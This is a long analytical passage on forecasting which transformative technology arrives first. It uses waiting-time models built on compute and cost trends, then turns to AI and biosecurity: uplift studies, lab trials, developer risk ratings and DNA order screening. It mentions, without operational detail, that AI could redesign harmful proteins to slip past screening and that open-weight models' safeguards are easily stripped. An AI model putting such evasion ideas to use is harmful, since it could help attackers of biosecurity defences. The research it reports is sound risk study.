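Deep learning and brain emulation both needed fast computers, and by the 2020s both had them, but AI had advanced much further. This may be because money buys computing more reliably than it buys knowledge of the brain. A company that spends ten times as much on computing gets roughly ten times as much of it, while a laboratory with ten times the budget may be no closer to knowing how a synapse's structure determines its strength. An input is scalable if its supply grows quickly and predictably when people spend more on it. The thesis is that the technology whose scarcest input is scalable will arrive first.

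In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the effect of extra funding on emulation would depend on the "funding elasticity" of whichever bottlenecks remained. If scanning speed or computing power was the limit, investors could fairly easily build more facilities, but extra money would do less to close gaps in neuroscience. They also wrote that microscopy and computational neuroscience depended on research grants and niche uses, so their funding was smaller and less steady than that of computers. They thought progress was hardest to forecast on the neglected tasks specific to emulation.

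### A model of waiting times

Suppose a technology needs several inputs. For each one, let R be the level the technology requires, P the present level, and g the growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the input grows each year. The waiting time for that input is

t = ln(R ÷ P) ÷ g.

The technology arrives after the longest of these waits, plus any delay D that nobody can shorten:

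arrival = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, …) + D.

For AI, take training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Suppose transformative AI needs 10,000 times as much as today's largest models, which is roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the field's inputs, shows training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year. The wait is then

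ln 10,000 ÷ ln 5 = 9.21 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 5.7 years.

For emulation, take the wiring map. At the recent zebrafish cost of $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, so a project with $1 billion needs the cost to fall 8,600-fold. By the estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold between the worm map of 1986 and 2025. At that average rate,

g = ln 165 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.131

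t = ln 8,600 ÷ 0.131 ≈ 69 years.

The two gaps are almost the same size, so nearly all of the difference comes from the growth rates. Rates from other technologies help show how much this matters. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing.

| Input | Assumed rate | Years to wait |
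|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times more training compute | 6x a year, the top of Epoch's range | 5.1 |
| | 5x a year | 5.7 |
| | 4x a year, the bottom of Epoch's range | 6.6 |
| | 2.5x a year, the growth in computing power of AI chips sold | 10.1 |
| Human brain map 8,600 times cheaper | 10% cheaper each year, like solar panels | 91 |
| | 12% cheaper each year, the average since 1986 | 69 |
| | 39% cheaper each year, like transistors | 18 |
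| | 57% cheaper each year, like DNA sequencing | 11 |
| | 76–83% cheaper each year, from estimates for a mouse map | 5–6 |

The last row compares Wellcome's 2023 estimate of the cost of mapping a mouse brain with the one Schons gives in Asimov Press. Nobody has paid either price, so the row shows how fast the forecasts have fallen, which may differ from the fall in actual costs.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, is even more optimistic. It cites an estimate that each mouse map would cost $7 million, after $10 million for equipment, if protein barcodes remove the need for proofreading. At the same cost per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 billion, which would close most of the gap in one step. The roadmap suggests that a cheap human map could be less than ten years away. The wait could therefore be that short or about seventy years, depending largely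 on whether protein barcoding works on whole brains.

Emulation needs other inputs besides the map, and in the model the slowest input determines when a technology arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years, and faster recently. At the five-year rate, going from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take 16.4 doublings, or 82 years. They think single-cell recordings of human brains will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons. Nobody has estimated how fast the knowledge needed to emulate a brain without such recordings is growing.

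### How long compute can keep growing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to AI progress: compute, better algorithms and data. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 could be trained with about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. If both trends hold, their combined effect would equal a ten-thousandfold increase in compute within three or four years.

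Companies have bought much of this growth. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Customers pay for part of this, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), revenue at the major AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year. Spending that grows faster than revenue depends on investors, who could stop funding it.

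Growth this fast can't last long. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to $2.5 trillion. Capital spending on AI by all companies is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on chip production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in new computing capacity at about 2.5x a year since 2024, slower than in 2023.

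Two other sources of compute growth are weakening. Developers have been training each new generation of models for longer, which has multiplied training compute by about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without the extra 1.4x, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, and a ten-thousandfold increase would take 7.2 years instead of 5.7. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build, so investors tend to expand in steps and check the returns before committing more. Epoch AI expects this to slow the growth of compute soon.

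An older Epoch AI projection of chip supply in 2030 implies a range of 200 to 10,000 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 operations. Limits on chip supply could delay AI by several years, but they would change the expected order only if the cost of brain maps also fell much faster than its long-run average and the neuroscience kept up.

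### Whether spending makes a technology cheaper

The thesis also assumes that money causes progress, and the best data on technology costs cannot confirm this. There are two common rules for predicting costs. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates the cost c of each unit to the total number y that manufacturers have ever made:

c = B × y^(−w).

Here B sets the starting cost and w sets how quickly experience lowers it. Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost only to time:

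c = B × e^(−mt).

Under Wright's law, people can speed up progress by making more. Under Moore's law, they can only wait.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and several others on 62 technologies. They hid the later years of each record, predicted them from the earlier years, and measured the errors. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. They did about equally well because production had grown exponentially in almost every case. If y grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes c = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that Wright's law can show an advantage only where production growth fluctuates widely. Few technologies provide such a test, so the records show that many costs fall at fairly steady rates, but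 not how much faster they would fall if someone spent more.

Even if Wright's law holds, production experience alone would not make a human brain map affordable. A typical technology gets about 20% cheaper each time total production doubles. The two large fly maps together contain about 300,000 neurons. Mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million, would double that total nearly eight times and cut the cost per neuron about sixfold. The target is an 8,600-fold reduction, so most of it has to come from new methods such as barcoding.

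Rates of progress are also less dependable than a single figure suggests. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies have more erratic costs, and that errors grow with the length of the forecast. In their simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of cost, τ years ahead, is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the usual size of the yearly fluctuations and m is the number of years of past data. The first term is the build-up of random shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true trend exactly. They applied the idea to a race between solar panels and a rival energy source whose cost stays flat. If solar starts out three times as expensive and gets 10% cheaper each year, it should catch up in about 11 years. But when the forecast allows for good and bad years coming in runs, as they do in real data, solar has only about a 78% chance of being cheaper after 20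 years. A forecast of which transformative technology comes first has much less to go on than this.

Both studies cover only technologies that people already make and sell. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production. An assembler for molecular manufacturing has no price yet, so its absence from the data is not evidence of how fast it would improve once somebody built one.

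### Why some technologies improve faster

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a reason why rates differ so much. In their model, a technology consists of many parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected parts goes down. If each change affects d parts, then after a large number of attempts n the cost falls in proportion to

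n^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1 and independent parts (d = 1), a tenfold reduction in cost takes ten times as many attempts. If each change affects three parts, it takes a thousand times as many. The total number of parts makes no difference to this rate.

In real designs, some parts have more connections than others, and the part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost. If only one part is this slow, the technology goes long periods without progress and then improves suddenly when someone finds a better version of that part. If several parts are equally slow, progress is steadier.

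Language models seem to have the easier kind of design, because engineers can install faster chips without changing the training text and add text without redesigning the chips. The parts of brain emulation seem to depend more on each other. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that scans would supply data for the brain models, while the models would have to guide the development of scanning. A new stain could require changes to the microscopes, the tracing software and the rules for each neuron. But nobody has measured d for either technology, so this comparison is a guess.

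*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The omission matters for emulation and molecular manufacturing, whose main gaps are in scientific knowledge. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who understands the technology should do better than the random inventor in their model.

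Their model counts attempts instead of years, so fields with quick experiments have an advantage. A researcher who tests one idea a day can test about 3,650 in a decade, which is too short a time for a child born from a selected embryo to reach adulthood.

### The four technologies compared

| Technology | Scarcest input | Growth rate | Time for one experiment | Early revenue | Delay nobody can shorten |
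|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Training compute | About 5x a year | Hours for a small model, months for the largest | Large and growing | Months |
| Brain emulation | Knowledge of how each neuron behaves | Unknown; neurons recorded at once grow about 1.15x a year | Months or years for each brain | Almost none | Little, since a copied adult needs no childhood |
| Molecular manufacturing | A first machine that can position molecules | No measurable trend | Often years between advances | None for the machine itself | Unknown |
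| Cognitive enhancement | Working human eggs made from stem cells | No regular trend | Months for each round of embryos, decades to see the adults | Clinics already sell embryo screening | About 20 years |

AI has the advantage in almost every column. But the entries for scarcest input are judgments, and the one for AI would have been controversial before 2020.

Emulation's place in the order depends partly on what people choose to fund. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates what one imaging method could do with $100 million of microscopes. At $250,000 each, that buys 400, which could image a mouse brain in 3.75 years and a human brain in about 9,000. Imaging the human brain in ten years would take 900 times as many microscopes, at a cost of $90 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes could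 also do it in a decade. At about $4 million each, they would cost $120 billion.

That is roughly a tenth of what companies now spend on AI infrastructure in a year, so money could multiply scanning capacity too, if anyone chose to invest it. Unfinished AI can already do useful work such as writing code, but a partial brain map has few buyers. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to hold back until they saw solid demonstrations, a plausible path to profit and a way to own what they developed. How fast an input grows therefore depends on early revenue as well as engineering.

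### Why nobody could apply this to AI in 2008

The thesis would have been hard to apply in 2008, because its formula needs the required level of input and nobody knew that level for AI. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by about a factor of a thousand, and they were estimates of what it takes to run a mind, which may be very different from what it takes to train one. Bostrom's estimate for evolving intelligence in simulation spanned a factor of 10^10. Supercomputers were getting ten times more powerful per dollar every 3.7 years, so moving from the bottom of that range to the top would take 37 years.

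The growth rate was also hard to foresee. Most forecasters extrapolated the price of computing, which implied that compute per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years, or about 1.9x a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, because companies also spent more on each model. Even a forecaster who knew that AI needed a ten-thousandfold increase would have predicted a wait of about 15 years instead of six.

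The biggest uncertainty was whether compute could replace insight. If AI required a new idea, no amount of hardware would help. Researchers could find out only by building larger models, and few people would risk the money before seeing results. AlexNet and later the scaling laws provided such results, but they did not show how much compute human-level ability would require.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% a year, compared with 39% for transistors. Cheap sequencing is an input to cognitive enhancement, so a forecaster who simply backed the technology with the fastest-improving input would have wrongly chosen enhancement over AI.

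### Cases that count against the thesis

Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. This drop in cost transformed genetics research and let researchers find the DNA variants behind polygenic scores. It has not transformed the economy, because reading DNA was only one of the things medicine and enhancement needed. Doctors still have to learn what a variant does and test treatments on patients, and parents who want to choose among embryos still have only a few. In the model, one waiting time fell almost to zero while the others did not change.

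A defender can reply that the thesis is about the scarcest input, and sequencing stopped being the scarcest. This is fair, but if the scarcest input is whatever turns out to have held a technology back, no case could count against the thesis. Testing it requires naming the input in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom did so for emulation when they named neuroscience as the part that money would help least, and they have been right so far. Nobody made an equally clear prediction for AI.

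Rule-based AI is another difficult case. Computers became far cheaper between the 1970s and the 2000s, but programs built from hand-written rules improved much less. The best-known example is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a machine common sense. Over decades, its staff wrote millions of logical rules stating everyday facts. A faster computer could apply the rules more quickly but could not write new ones, so the scarce input was skilled people's time. Each new rule could also interact with many older ones, which would correspond to a high d in McNerney and colleagues' model.

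Compute did help programs with hand-written rules when the task was mostly search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using hand-written rules for judging positions and chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Compute was decisive in chess but nearly useless for giving programs common sense. It was clearly scalable all along, but how much it helps depends on the method, and it took learned networks to turn compute into broad ability.

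Nuclear power shows that money doesn't always make a technology cheaper. Governments and companies invested heavily in it, but nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive over the period that Farmer and Lafond examined. For several decades, experts underestimated its cost by about a factor of three. Thirteen of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's full collection showed no clear improvement.

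The better-funded side lost the race to build an aeroplane. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew, having spent about $1,000 of their own money. They had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air, which Langley had neglected. They had also tested around 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, which made their experiments quick and cheap.

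### What scalability can and cannot predict

DNA sequencing shows that one scalable input is not enough for a technology to come first. Everything else the technology needs must also be already available or possible to buy. For AI, the text, the training method and suitable chips all happened to be available already. Emulation could use the same chips, but nobody had collected the brain data it needed.

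Scalable inputs aren't necessary for a technology to arrive first, either. The Wright brothers succeeded because of an insight, and a single insight might still produce brain-like AI or a working molecular assembler. The model can't predict when such an insight will come, so a forecast based on scalable inputs will always favour the technologies whose progress is easiest to measure.

This evidence is therefore suggestive, though better than some alternatives. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT Technology Review had a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies, probably because it concentrated on scientific advances. The paper suggests watching for products that become feasible as their components improve, especially components such as computer chips that have improved rapidly for decades. Large neural networks fit that description well, but so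 did Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation hardware, so even this advice can pick out a technology that has one good component and lacks several others.

The scarcest input can also change after a technology takes the lead. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits of current methods, calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10^27 operations could make good use of 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can train on the same text several times, and images, video and audio might triple the available data. But Epoch expects web text to grow by only about half by 2030. Reinforcement learning needs less text but more tasks with checkable answers. If text or checkable tasks are now scarcer than compute, another fivefold increase in compute will produce less progress than the last one did.

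## From biotechnology as an earlier danger to biotechnology through AI

People who worried about engineered pandemics expected biotechnology to threaten humanity before AI did. They argued that a laboratory accident or a small group of terrorists could cause a catastrophe with methods that already existed or soon would, whereas machine intelligence was probably decades away. Unlike supporters of emulation or nanotechnology, they did not have to show that biotechnology would transform the economy. Since about 2020 the two subjects have overlapped, and much of the concern is now about what AI will let people do with biology.

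### A danger that needed no breakthrough

By the early 2000s there were already examples of the dangers of biotechnology. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. The same year, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In 2002 an American team built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

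The British astronomer Martin Rees made the best-known case for biotechnology as an earlier danger in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, where he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. Biological work, unlike nuclear weapons, needs few rare materials or large facilities, so Rees expected more people to become able to do great harm as the techniques spread. He also discussed nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as more distant dangers.

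Rees offered a bet, quoted by UnHerd, that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties over six months or less, beginning by the end of 2020 at the latest. According to Ridley, the psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400. Covid-19 killed well over a million people before the deadline, but Rees wins only if the virus came from a laboratory, and nobody has settled that. In their 2021 essay, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees recalled that some better-informed colleagues had thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did.

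A dispute over influenza research showed how close the danger seemed to specialists. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters said the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy the work to cause harm. An American advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details, and in January 2012 flu researchers stopped such experiments for a period that lasted a year. The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them that year. The board's original request made sense only if written instructions were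 a large part of what an attacker lacked, and people now dispute the same point about chatbots.

By 2020 the ranking of dangers had changed, at least among writers on the long-term future. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. The participants in the 2008 Oxford survey had also put AI above engineered pandemics as a cause of extinction. But these rankings are by severity, so someone could accept all of Ord's numbers and still think the biological danger would come first.

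### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

AlphaFold 2 was the clearest early sign that deep learning would affect biology directly. What a protein does depends largely on the shape it folds into, and working out one shape by experiment could take months or years. The program, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids:

1. Software searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other.
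2. A neural network works on two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids in the protein. In 48 rounds it uses each table to update the other. It also makes the pairs consistent with geometry: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
3. A second network turns the table of pairs into a position and orientation in space for each amino acid.
4. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times. It then gives a confidence score for each part of the structure.

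The test was CASP, a contest held every two years, in which the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score is

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 75%, 92%, 98% and 100% within those distances scores about 91. The organisers informally treated 90 as comparable with experiment. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest proteins, for which no similar structure was known. DeepMind's first version had scored just under 60 on the hardest proteins two years earlier.

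AlphaFold 2 needed surprisingly little computing. DeepMind trained it in a few weeks on hardware equal to perhaps 100 to 200 graphics processors. The scarce input was data, about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive since the 1970s. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot predict whether a virus will spread. But it beat specialists at a problem they had worked on for fifty years, and tools that design new proteins soon followed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

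### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI that could help with biology: chatbots and other large language models, and biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to design proteins or other biological parts.

| | Large language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, including scientific papers and discussion forums | Biological data such as protein sequences |
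| Who gains most | People with little expertise | Specialists |
| Main fear | Many more people can do what experts already can | Experts can make something worse than anything in nature |
| Limits in 2023 | Invented facts, and little help with manual skill | Mostly proteins with simple, single functions |

Sandbrink's worst case is a chatbot operating a design tool for someone who could not use it alone. He also thought design tools might make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States left its biological weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s, partly because they might harm its own troops, and a more predictable weapon would reduce that risk.

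How much a chatbot can help depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. Sandbrink expected AI to help little with "somatic" knowledge, such as the feel of handling a pipette. AI could help more with tricks that people could write down but usually don't, and with knowledge scattered across several specialities. Laboratory robots might eventually replace some manual skill.

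Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative. In one exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. But the exercise had no comparison group with only a search engine, so it could not measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it.

### The first controlled studies

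Two studies in January 2024 added a comparison group. The RAND Corporation, an American think-tank, had twelve teams of three people plan a biological attack on paper over seven weeks. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. None of the plans was good enough to work as written.

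OpenAI's study was larger. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. The biologists got a version without the usual refusals. Judges marked all participants' answers out of 10. With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and participants did no laboratory work in either.

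Models soon became much better at written questions. A researcher on a later trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 such questions. Novices with AI help scored 28%, above the leading experts' average of 22% but well below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone.

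*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern across a wider range of questions. Novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. These effects are large, but every task could be done at a computer.

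### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals cannot explain the result.

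The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without. The planners and a panel of forecasters had expected something very different:

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, notes that so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could reverse the result. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

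They therefore decided, after seeing the data, to pool all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work, even where they did not finish.

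Participants found the models less helpful than they had hoped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Its results therefore don't put an upper limit on what AI can do now, or give a realistic estimate of a novice's chance of success.

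### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad planning was another cause of failure. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that laboratory skill was the barrier. Before one of the hands-on tasks, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

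The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 ÷ 29), rather than 21% (12 ÷ 56). It could be lower for novices in general, since those who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the earlier mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it is still a prediction, because by November 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

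Experts may gain more than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 33 biologists with doctorates to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Judges considered none of the plans fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with experts in a laboratory.

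### AI-designed viruses and orders for DNA

In September 2025, a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first complete viral genomes written by AI. The viruses were phages, which infect bacteria. The team used a well-studied phage as a template and tested about 300 designs. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of them infected and killed *E. coli*. The developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

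RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) treats the result as a warning sign but notes that these viruses cannot infect people. A phage genome is tiny and bacteria are easy to test on, so a success rate of about 5% was enough. A designer of human viruses would have no such quick and harmless test. But Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model trained on good biological data can do this kind of design. Limits on computing power, which might slow the largest language models, would do little to slow design tools.

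A design becomes dangerous only when someone makes it, and most people have to order the DNA from a company. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. They tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. They warned the screening companies before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which specialists cautiously praised, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

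### How developers rate their own models

The companies' own ratings make much the same division as Sandbrink's. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Critical if it could help experts create dangerous new ones. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help novices in this way.

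Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, Anthropic rates known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it applies strict safeguards because it cannot rule out that its best models would help people with basic technical training. For novel weapons, the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August update to that threshold, so ratings from before and after the update may not be comparable.

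The companies that sell the models make these ratings under uncertainty. A cautious rating hinders ordinary biologists, because blocking dangerous questions also blocks some of theirs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 after too many false alarms. Anthropic kept its restrictions on work, such as virology and toxicology, that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

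Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models were nearly as capable as the leading closed models, and their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

### Whether the laboratory is still the barrier

Those who think biological risk now comes through AI start from the premise that few people want to kill millions, and few of those are good biologists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If he is right, the risk will grow as models improve, whatever happens in biology.

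Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, replies that an attack requires many physical steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing all of them is

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%.

AI might help with some steps and leave the rest as hard as before. If it raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would be 0.9^3 × 0.5^4, or about 4.6%. That is still low, as Olvera argues, but it is almost six times higher than before, which would matter if many people tried. The calculation assumes one attempt at each step. Someone with three independent attempts at each step, at the original 50% odds, would have an 87.5% chance per step and a 39% chance overall. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who does not understand a failure will probably repeat it.

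The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons gives Olvera's view some support, since the Japanese cult had money, a laboratory and a virologist with a doctorate. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who served on the American advisory board during the flu dispute, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Researchers have to know why an experiment failed, and they do not learn that from textbooks. Sandbrink, however, thought a good AI assistant might have solved some of the cult's problems.

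Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, about 94% of novices did not finish in eight weeks, so combining even "basic" skills takes time. Jia and colleagues have long laboratory experience and work at SecureBio, a non-profit that aims to prevent such misuse.

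Automation could eventually make the argument about human hands less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built, supplied and repaired it, and it handled only DNA and RNA, with no living cells. Turner concludes that AutoDNA does not show that novices could do dangerous work. Ordinary laboratories have changed less. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less with experiments.

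Evidence of misuse is thin and hard to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers five cases from 2026 in which Anthropic banned working scientists but said it could not claim that they intended harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes one of these cases, in which a scientist was preparing a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, apparently for a military body. The case resembles the flu dispute of 2011, except that the scientist used a chatbot. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

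Some biological dangers hardly involve AI. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists judged from progress in synthetic biology that building one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They asked researchers not to try. AI might shorten the decade, but the danger would remain even if AI development stopped.

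A new laboratory trial with 2026 models would help most to settle the dispute. If the trial was large enough to detect a doubling in the completion rate, and novices using the models still finished no more often than people with a search engine, the case that laboratory skill is the main barrier would be much stronger. If a third of the novices using the models finished, that case would be hard to defend.

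### The old order with AI inside it

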